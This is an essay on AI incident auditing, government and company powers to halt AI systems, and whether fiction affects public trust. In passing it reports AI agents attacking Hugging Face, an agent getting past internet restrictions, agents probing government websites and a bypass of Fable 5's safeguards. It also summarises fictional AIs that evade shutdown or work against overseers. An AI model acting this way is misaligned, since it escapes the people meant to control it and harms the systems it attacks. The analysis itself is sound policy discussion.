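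Illinois's SB 315 would require large developers to have outside audits instead of relying on their goodwill, but it would not ensure that the auditors are independent. If the developer picks and pays the firm, as companies do with their accountants, the bill lets the developer decide whether two of the five tests are met. Auditing whether a developer follows its safety plan is also different from investigating a particular incident.

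California's bill AB 1405 would create a public registry where AI auditors enrol with a state agency and people can report an auditor's misconduct. Citizens could use it to learn who the auditors are and whether anyone has complained about them, but it would not give the auditors access to anything. Its main use may be as a list from which someone other than the developer could choose an auditor.

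The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has legal powers and independence that the auditors lack. It can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce its demands. Congress funds it, and the companies it investigates have no say in who runs it. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

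The FTC does less well on publication, because it normally keeps its investigations confidential. If it takes no action, the public may never learn what it found. Its independence from President Trump is also in some doubt, since he dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. An inquiry can be entirely independent of the companies and still face pressure from a White House that favours or dislikes them. The NTSB is exposed to the same pressure, since Trump removed one of its members in May 2025. People who distrust the administration may therefore discount what both agencies find, whatever their legal powers.

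### Auditors who depend on the audited

Critics of private auditing have a strong example in Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position can fail without taking bribes, by giving a valued client the benefit of the doubt too often.

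Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment that changed these rules for a random subset of 473 plants. The researchers assigned these plants an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old rules often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not, and their plants then polluted less.

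The researchers changed several rules at once, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from payment and how much from the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than the conduct of an AI agent that no longer exists. But the study is good evidence that auditors who behave badly under one arrangement can behave well under another, which suggests the arrangement deserves more attention than the auditors' characters.

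Defenders of groups such as METR can reply that these groups take no fee from developers, so the Enron problem does not arise. That answers the part of the objection about money, but evaluators can also depend on developers for access. An evaluator that no developer will admit has nothing to evaluate, and the footnote by Wijk and colleagues shows that they felt this pressure. Personal ties may matter too. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and few people have the necessary skills without having worked at a developer.

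METR sometimes disagrees in public with the companies it evaluates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator captured by the company would have had little reason to publish that. But the disagreement was mild, since it was about a threshold and not the main conclusion, and it is little evidence of what METR would do if the truth could ruin a company about to go public.

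Some supporters would add that a limited inquiry is better than none, which is mostly right if the investigators state the limits as plainly as Wijk and colleagues did. But ministers used the Ombudsman's limited inquiry into Robodebt as if it had cleared the scheme. A developer could do the same with a favourable audit, and most people would hear about the verdict but not the audit's scope.

The remedy from Gujarat would be fairly easy to copy for AI incidents. After a serious incident, a regulator could choose an investigator from a registry such as California's and pay the fee from a levy on all large developers. Investigators would no longer depend on the company for money or their next appointment. Legislators would still have to give investigators the right to demand records and to publish without the company's approval. Because few groups are qualified, legislators might also have to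 accept investigators who had recently worked for another developer.

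## The power to halt an AI system in an emergency

Investigators arrive after the damage. In an AI emergency, somebody may have to stop a system before anyone knows what has gone wrong, and a common argument holds that distrusted officials and companies will do this badly. It has three premises:

1. A response to an AI emergency works only if other people cooperate with it.
2. People cooperate only with responders they trust.
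3. Secrecy lowers trust.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't quite follow that responders who keep secrets will fail. Secrecy might lower trust but still leave enough for the response to work. And people who discover the secrecy a month later, when the response is already over, can withhold their cooperation only from the next one.

Experiments on redacted documents and vague vaccine messages reasonably support the third premise, at least when people notice that someone is withholding information. Whether the other two hold depends heavily on the kind of halt the emergency requires.

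### Whose cooperation a halt needs

A developer needs almost no one except its engineers to switch off its own model. Corvane, the fictional developer, stopped its agent within an hour, and the hospital patients' opinion of the company made no difference.

How much cooperation a recall needs depends on where the model runs. If it runs on computers the developer controls and customers reach it over the internet, the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once. If the developer has let people download the model, there may be copies on thousands of machines, and the recall works only if the machines' owners delete them. Some owners would want proof of the danger first, and others would refuse.

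Shutting down networks would take far more goodwill. If an agent were spreading through the systems of hospitals and banks, the people who run them would have to disconnect them on an official's word, despite serious disruption to their own work and perhaps harm to patients. Everyone else would have to manage without card payments and without rushing to withdraw cash. An international halt would be harder still, because a government that stops its own developers has to believe that other governments are stopping theirs, and nobody has the authority to order all of them to stop.

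Officials may also need cooperation before they can decide on a halt. When the US government suspended Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acted on a report by Amazon researchers. If companies come to expect such reports to lead to sudden bans, they may write fewer. So the first premise is true of most halts, but the "other people" may be a handful of companies rather than the public.

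### What the pandemic showed about trust

The main evidence that trust helps in an emergency comes from COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) compared infections in 177 countries and territories between January 2020 and September 2021. The study adjusted for factors such as season, altitude, income and population density, then tested whether the remaining differences were correlated with any of 28 measures of health care, government and society.

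Countries where more people trusted the government, or one another, had fewer infections, but official scores of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that, if the association with trust were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 13% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in other people might have prevented about 40%. The uncertainty is large, with ranges of roughly 6% to 18% for trust in government and 24% to 51% for trust in other people.

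Two smaller comparisons had similar results. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, studied deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries and found that both kinds of trust improved outcomes. Casey also found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than high-trust societies. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports lower mortality where people trusted each other more.

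None of this proves that trust saved lives. Bollyky and colleagues warned that they had not designed their study to find causes, and high-trust countries also tend to have less corruption and inequality. Their surveys of trust ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their government was coping, and good handling may have produced their trust rather than resulted from it.

Even if the association is causal, it may not carry over to AI. Governments fighting the virus asked billions of people to change how they lived for many months, whereas a developer could withdraw a model with a few engineers working for an evening. The study's results are consistent with this difference mattering, since trust was associated with fewer infections, which depend on what everybody does, but not with the share of infected people who died, which depends much more on age. Public trust might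 therefore matter more for a long network shutdown, which would also disrupt many people's lives, than for a halt inside a data centre.

The larger figure for trust between people may be more relevant. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people take precautions partly because they expect others to do the same. Rival developers or governments would be in a similar position if each had to stop work in the belief that the others had stopped too, though no one has tested this analogy.

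### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter and that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

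Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

The legal basis was export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

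It is doubtful whether either provision covers a chatbot, because a person who types a question into Fable never receives the model itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

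The government published very little. An official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg published the text four days after the order. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026) reports that House members of both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to demand a justification. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and this time Lutnick announced it himself on X, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Users regained access on 1 July.

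The two sides gave different accounts of why it happened. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model when asked. He said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which is unlikely to have acted out of malice because it is a large investor in Anthropic.

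Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had produced only routine defensive work. Fable had found some software weaknesses and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and competitors' models. If that is right, suspending Fable alone protected hardly anyone. Anthropic also said that government researchers who tested its safeguards before and after it improved them agreed that they were extremely strong. But both claims come from the company that wanted its product back, and the officials may have had evidence or fears that they did not share.

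Others suspected the government of a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon had named the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greeted the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw it out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) mentions the speculation that Anthropic was being singled out, and argues that the Commerce Department could end that speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and what would remove it. The department could have published this guidance, the order and the order's legal basis without describing the method.

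The episode counts against the second premise of the cooperation argument. The order was secret, its legal basis was shaky and Anthropic thought it was a mistake, yet the company shut off both models worldwide within hours. Anthropic did not need to trust the Commerce Department to obey it. A government can get this kind of cooperation from any company it can punish, but not from a foreign rival or from millions of people with copies of a model on their own computers.

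Distrust and haste did make the halt worse in other ways. The order targeted foreigners but also cut off Americans, including those who used the models to defend networks. Rozenshtein noted that excluding Anthropic's foreign staff could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Officials might have avoided both effects if they had spent a day working out the order with the company. But by Sacks's account, they had already tried to settle the matter and been refused, so they may not be solely to blame. Bove called the eventual settlement a "fragile truce".

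### Pauses that only the company can see

The public has even less information when a developer pauses its own work. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The pause covered "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, in this case to prepare them for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this type until 28 August, according to its own post *Path to Astra* (2026).

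A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It would neither train them nor run them with access to tools such as a web browser. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had got past internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised not to resume training until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that condition.

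Outsiders could not see either pause. When Anthropic withdrew Fable, millions of people found that it no longer worked, but the public cannot see a training run stop in a data centre. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Outsiders could notice that the model had not come out, but companies also delay products for ordinary commercial reasons.

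There are still reasons to believe OpenAI. Pausing was expensive, and many employees would have known if the announcement was false, so a lie could easily have leaked. Evaluators working inside the company, as METR's now do at Anthropic, could check directly whether it had paused.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped this pledge from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the document that sets out its safety rules. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

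| Decision | Could outsiders check that it happened? | Could they check the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 (June) | Yes, users lost access | Partly, since Anthropic and the government's defenders disagreed about the danger |
| OpenAI's first pause (August) | No | Partly, from the later reports on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's second pause (September) | No | Hardly, and news agencies named different causes |
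| Anthropic's withdrawn pledge (February) | Yes, by comparing versions of the policy | Yes, because the reason is an argument that anyone can assess |

The argument for withdrawing the pledge is that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful ones overtake it. This has some merit, and a promise the company no longer meant to keep would have misled anyone who relied on it. But the pledge also gave critics a standard to hold Anthropic to. Having promised less, the company can now continue where the pledge would have required it to stop, without breaking its word.

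Anthropic applies the cooperation argument to competing developers. No developer will stop for long unless it expects the others to stop, and they have little reason to trust each other's promises to do so. A government could solve this problem by ordering all of them to stop at once, but the June order applied to only one developer.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. His administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

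The Super Intelligence Force's name suggests more power than it is known to have. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump did not say what its powers would be, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordination rather than conventional regulation. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will review how federal agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing laws. It has 120 days to report on what the government's role should be, which would put the deadline at about 1 February 2027.

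The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which it announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and serve as the department's main contact with the Force. This may help to punish misuse afterwards, but it does not settle who may stop a model while harm is still spreading.

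By December 2026, the Force's known tasks were advising and coordinating, and none included ordering a halt. Its leaders have some powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can demand documents from companies. But none of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, which ordered the only government halt of a leading American model so far. If the Force called a hospital and urged it to disconnect a product, the hospital would have good reason to ask which law the caller was relying on.

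The Force also has two aims that may conflict. Trump asked it to keep the United States ahead in AI as well as to protect Americans, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Halting an American model could reduce that lead. Weighing both aims might help the Force avoid needless shutdowns. But if it decided against a halt, outsiders could not tell whether the danger had been small or staying ahead had seemed more important.

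### Two imagined emergencies

In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer that no one can attack or switch off. Colossus soon discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines begin exchanging messages that no human can follow. When the leaders of both countries cut the link, each machine launches a missile. The leaders restore the link too late to stop one of the missiles, which destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

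Both governments lie about the missile launches. The Americans announce that a missile went off course in a test and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite for the loss of the town. These stories deceive only the people who now live under Colossus's threat, since Colossus fired one of the missiles itself. The governments have a better reason for their later secrecy, because Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, joins a plan to replace the missiles' triggers with fakes, and Colossus would hear anything they told the public.

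The plan fails anyway because Colossus has been watching all along. It detonates two of the missiles as punishment, killing thousands. Greater public trust would not have helped, because by then citizens could do nothing to stop the machine. The two governments also cooperate quite well once both are frightened, despite their deep distrust of each other, which is some evidence against the second premise.

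Secrecy may have done its harm well before the emergency. The government built Colossus in secret, so nobody outside the project could question the decision to build a weapon system without an off switch while that decision could still be changed. The film does not show that anyone would have listened.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a case in which people can still halt an AI system. OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, uses an AI system called Agent-4 to do most of its research. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The public learns of this in October 2027, when an insider leaks a memo to *The New York Times*. People are furious, foreign governments protest, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

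That committee has to choose between continuing to use Agent-4 and slowing down, with a Chinese competitor only months behind. The scenario has two endings. If the committee continues, AI eventually kills nearly everybody. If it slows down, humans stay in control, though a very small number of them hold most of the power. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not recommend even the second ending.

In this story, the committee would not exist without the leak and the public's anger. But the public has no say in the decision, and the committee does not need its trust to restrict Agent-4, because the system runs on computers that OpenBrain controls. The committee does lack China's cooperation. Both stories were written to be frightening, and neither is evidence about how governments behave. But they show that the cooperation argument can leave out who is able to stop the machine at all.

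### Distrust as a weakness and as a check

Some legal scholars think too much suspicion of government is dangerous in an emergency. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about terrorism, that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in a crisis because it can act faster and keep secrets better. By this reasoning, a company or court that insists on proof before an AI agent is halted may give it time to spread. Pandemic evidence also suggests that whole populations may ignore instructions from officials they don't believe. Bollyky and colleagues cite surveys from the Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance and accept vaccines.

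The opposing view is that emergency power is prone to abuse and error, so people should be slow to trust anyone who claims it. Fable is a possible example, but aviation offers a clearer one. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The American regulator, which had approved the aircraft, at first let it keep flying. China grounded it the day after the Ethiopian crash, the European regulator a day later, and the United States on 13 March. If the other regulators had trusted the American one, the aircraft would probably have flown longer.

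Distrust sped up the halt in this case, contrary to the first view. The regulators who acted on it had the legal power to ground aircraft and the knowledge to judge the risk, while an anxious citizen has neither. Distrust is therefore most useful in people who can check or overrule a decision, and most harmful in those who can only obey or ignore an instruction.

The case for distrust is strong when one company runs the model on its own computers. The government can compel the company, so suspicion causes little delay, and the decision affects enough people to deserve a challenge. The case is weaker for a network shutdown, because thousands of organisations would have to act before anyone could review the evidence.

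Emergency responders may not need to be trusted themselves if they can work through people who are. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, officials trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households and find the sick. Bollyky and colleagues credit efforts of this kind with helping to end the epidemic. Similarly, a hospital that doubts the White House might act on a warning from its own security team or professional body. Officials would have to share the facts with those people first.

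### Rules written before the emergency

Most proposals to reconcile the two views would let officials act fast but limit what they can do and for how long. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for halting advanced models. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent and fair statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written days before the order that such a power would need "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The company has an obvious interest in rules that restrain the government, as does anyone who depends on its products.

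A law passed before an emergency would settle who may order a halt and on what evidence. Without one, the Commerce Department had to stretch a rule about foreign military intelligence to cover every foreigner, and lawyers then argued about exports instead of danger. The California plan for emergency shutdowns would be clearer because it requires an imminent catastrophic threat. But legislators cannot foresee every emergency, so officials may stretch the law again if it defines the danger narrowly, and a broad definition will not restrain anyone.

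Time limits address the fear that a temporary power will become permanent. Bruce Ackerman's "The Emergency Constitution" (2004) proposes that legislators should have to renew emergency powers every few months by ever larger majorities, rising to 80%. The rising threshold matters because renewal can otherwise become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades. An order to halt a model could expire sooner, perhaps after a few days, unless officials brought better evidence to a court.

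The government could publish its reasons on the same day as the order. The statement would only need to name the system, the official, the law and the general kind of danger, and could leave out anything that would help an attacker. In June, such a statement would have exposed the government to an awkward question about why it had not restricted other models with the same abilities. Officials might have reconsidered the order if they had no good answer.

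A reviewer with legal powers could later examine the evidence that officials could not publish at the time. People who distrust the government might be more willing to comply with a halt if they knew that a wrongful order would have consequences. But reviewing only the halts that were ordered would encourage officials to avoid ordering them. A company that loses its product for 18 days will complain to Congress and the newspapers, while the people a halt would have protected may never learn that anyone considered one. Reviewers would therefore need the records of every request for a halt, including those that officials refused.

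## Whether fiction changes trust

HAL, Colossus and Asimov's lost robot all appear in stories where officials hide or mishandle a dangerous machine. If such stories lead people to expect a cover-up, fiction may partly explain why the public doubts those who handle AI incidents. People often confuse this claim with the claims that science fiction makes the public afraid of AI itself and that films have prompted presidents to make policy. A film could have any one of these effects without the others, so each claim needs separate evidence.

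### Films about governments

Oliver Stone's *JFK* (1991) presents the murder of President Kennedy as a conspiracy that the government covered up. For a 1995 article, the psychologists Lisa Butler, Cheryl Koopman and Philip Zimbardo surveyed 53 people who were about to see the film and 54 who had just seen it. Those who had seen it were angrier, more inclined to believe in a cover-up, and less inclined to vote or give money to a political campaign. The two groups' general political judgements were mostly no different.

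The lack of difference in general judgements is weak evidence because the groups were small. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 19 percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a 10-point fall in trust. Both groups had chosen to see the film, which makes them more comparable than fans and non-fans. But viewers were not randomly assigned to answer before or after it, and nobody checked whether the anger lasted.

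Other films show officials in a good light. In *'Argo' and 'Zero Dark Thirty'*, Pautz (2015) showed 69 undergraduates one of these films about the CIA. In *Argo*, an agent smuggles six Americans out of Tehran by pretending to make a film. In *Zero Dark Thirty*, an analyst tracks down Osama bin Laden. About a quarter of the viewers changed their opinion of the government, many of them for the better. The share who trusted it most or all of the time rose from 51% to 60%, a difference of about six people.

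Pautz compared each student's answers before and after the film but described no control group. Some students may have changed their answers because they had guessed what the study was about. Pautz says the results cannot show that the films caused the change. Both films celebrate operations the CIA had kept secret, so if the films did cause the change, viewers may not mind secrecy when the operation succeeds and they learn about it afterwards.

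Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested more directly whether dark fiction lowers trust. They ran three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 college-age people. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against cruel rulers, and watched scenes from the film. A control group saw nothing. Participants then said how far they agreed that politicians generally have good intentions, usually tell the truth in public and can be trusted to do what is right. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these statements are about benevolence and integrity but hardly about ability.

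Trust in politicians, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.39 among people given *The Hunger Games* and 0.37 in the control group. The standard error of the difference was about 0.02, so the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.02 and a rise of 0.06. That rules out a large immediate drop in trust, which the *JFK* survey could not do.

The story did lead people to rate political violence as more justified. Jones and Paris asked how far various actions are justified "if a government is perceived as unjust". The average rating for armed rebellion was 0.27 among those given *The Hunger Games* and 0.20 in the control group. For violent protest, the averages were 0.27 and 0.21. On the political science site Good Authority, Jones and Paris report that violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* films, which lack the political theme of *The Hunger Games*, produced no significant increase.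 Real news footage of anti-government protests in Thailand also had little effect.

*The Hunger Games* therefore seems to have changed what people think is justified against an unjust government, but not whether they distrust their own politicians. This is closer to a change in when people consider a government legitimate than to a change in trust. After an AI incident, readers of such books might believe the first official statement as readily as anyone else, then resist more strongly if it turned out to be a lie. The experiments did not test this, and participants answered all the questions soon after the story.

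Films can influence people's policy views for at least two weeks. In *Moving Pictures*, Adkins and Castle randomly assigned 268 students to watch one of three films and told them the study was about film ratings. Among those who saw *The Rainmaker*, in which an insurance company refuses to pay for a young man's leukaemia treatment, average support for a new agency to oversee insurers rose from 3.09 to 3.52 on a five-point scale, and was 3.39 two weeks later. Support did not rise among students who saw a film about a rock band. *The Rainmaker* had no detectable effect on support for government-run health care, which politicians had been arguing about since 2009.

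Adkins and Castle did not ask about trust, but the plot of *The Rainmaker* is closer to an AI incident than that of *The Hunger Games*. In the film, a company harms someone who depends on it, and viewers concluded that somebody should supervise such companies. A film about a dishonest AI developer might have less effect, because most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI in 2026 and the subject was constantly in the news.

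| Study | People | Compared with | Last asked | Trust in government or politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 54 who had seen *JFK* | 53 about to see it | After the film | General political judgements mostly unchanged |
| Pautz | 69 students | Their own earlier answers | After the film | Rose from 51% to 60% |
| Jones and Paris | 649 in the comparison of trust, mostly of college age | Random group that saw nothing | After the story | No significant change |
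| Adkins and Castle | 268 students | Random group that saw another film | Two weeks later | Not asked |

The political scientist Robert Robins, writing about *JFK*, argued that films mostly "solidify and exaggerate" beliefs people already hold. Adkins and Castle found no sign that a film's effect depended on the viewer's party, which is weak evidence against Robins's claim. However, they had only about 90 viewers per film, too few to detect anything but a large difference between Republicans and Democrats.

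Films about wrongdoing probably do not generally discourage people from taking part in politics, although *JFK* seemed to. *Feeling moved by a film may prompt people to reflect and engage* (Dolan, 2025) describes research on German television theme nights that included fictional dramas. The research suggests that moving films about political or moral issues may encourage viewers to think about those issues and become politically active.

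These studies offer little evidence that fiction in general lowers trust in government. The effect probably depends on whether a story shows officials lying or succeeding. None of the studies used a story about AI, and nobody seems to have tested whether reading "Little Lost Robot" makes people quicker to suspect a developer of hiding something.

### Science fiction and attitudes to AI

Campaigners who want to ban weapons that select their own targets call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which they describe on Good Authority. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots", and asked everyone which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the respondents answered the film and series questions before giving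 their opinion of the weapons, so that what they had watched would be fresh in their minds.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. But when respondents explained their fears in their own words, most gave moral or military reasons and few mentioned science fiction. After an earlier survey, Carpenter had concluded that the campaigners were channelling public concern rather than creating it.

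Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not what people had watched over the years, so the difference between heavy and light viewers is only a correlation. The effect of the reminder on heavy viewers is better evidence that fiction changes opinions, because the researchers assigned the reminder at random. But this effect comes from a small part of the sample, and anyone who compares enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

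For AI in general, the correlation can run the other way. Paul Brewer and colleagues reported in 2022 that Americans who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of AI. Films may both reduce and increase support, since *The Terminator* makes armed robots look terrifying and *Star Trek* makes talking computers look useful. But people who already like technology could also be choosing to watch films about it. Young men, for example, tend to be keener on both. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, but adjusting for a lifelong interest in technology is much harder.

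Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to watch science-fiction films, as Adkins and Castle did with legal and romantic films, and questioning them again some weeks later. Even this experiment would measure only the effect of one more film beyond those each viewer had already seen.

People can also pick up ideas from films they have never watched. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering, in two rounds between 2021 and 2025. Of the 60, 45 did not like science fiction, yet many students described scenes from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when asked for a very bad future involving AI. In about a third of the interviews, students simply named a film and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. Their good futures were much vaguer, with better hospitals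 and schools but few details.

The students did not usually expect the films to come true, though they thought milder versions of the same problems might. This suggests another reason Young and Carpenter's reminder had so little effect: nearly everyone may already associate AI with *The Terminator*. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate how much fiction has influenced both.

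These images may also affect how people judge a real incident, although Vicsek and Pinter did not study this. The students could easily picture a war against robots, but popular films rarely show a security team taking 29 days to send an email. Someone who expects an AI incident to look like *The Terminator* might find the Medicare breach too dull to worry about and excuse OpenAI's delay. Someone else might see the breach as the first sign of a catastrophe like the one in the film. Both would be reacting without looking at how the company behaved.

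### Films that presidents watched

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and, thinking it is a game, nearly starts a war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983. At a White House meeting four days later, he explained the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it for a week and replied that the problem was much worse than the president thought. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government systems.

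NSDD-145 does not mention *WarGames*. It warns that foreign states, terrorists and criminals could exploit the government's communications and computers, and it replaced a Carter-era directive on protecting telecommunications. The claim that Reagan's question led to the directive therefore depends on Kaplan's account of the fifteen months between them. There were other reasons for concern in that period. In the summer of 1983, the FBI identified a group of young Milwaukee hackers who had entered computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital.

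*WarGames* probably made Reagan ask about the problem sooner than he otherwise would have, and officials tend to investigate when a president asks. The film also reflected a real expert's concern, since its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967. In a 1984 report on a computer crime bill, a House committee called the film a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines.

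Even a president's own account of his feelings may reveal little about a film's effect on policy. In October 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to deter such a war, which was already his policy.

The story about Joe Biden rests on weaker evidence. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, one weekend at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

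In his light-hearted remark, Reed did not claim that the film led to the order. Biden had discussed AI with company leaders in May 2023 and with outside experts in June. The film opened on 12 July, and nine days later the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. Unless Biden saw the film well before the public did, it came too late to have prompted work on the order. It might have made him more insistent, but Reed also described Biden's alarm at fake images and cloned voices, which already existed outside fiction.

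*JFK* left some viewers less willing to vote, but it also has a better claim than either of these films to have changed policy. It ended with a statement that the files of a congressional inquiry into the assassination would stay closed until 2029. In October 1992, less than a year after the film's release, Congress passed a law to open the government's records and created an independent board to review what agencies wanted to withhold. In its 1998 final report, the board called the film largely fictional but confirmed that the statement about the files was true and credited the film with helping to bring about the law.

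*JFK* influenced officials through public pressure, while *WarGames* and some other stories reached them directly. Jones and Paris mention research by Daniel Furman III and Paul Musgrave, who found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers influenced foreign policy under Reagan and the first President Bush. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, though that doesn't show he acted on it.

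In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) examined how fiction works among people who try to influence officials. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended important campaign events. In an earlier blog post, *Friday Nerd Blogging*, she described how jokes about fiction could make an argument less tense and help people with very different views feel part of the same group.

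Interviews are an imperfect way to find out whether fiction persuaded these campaigners. People may not know where their convictions came from, and campaigners whose opponents accuse them of confusing films with reality have a reason to play down the films' influence. In the blog post, Carpenter said that journalists and independent bloggers made most of the comparisons with science fiction. But the campaigners made them too. In 2014 Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published an article called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

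### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

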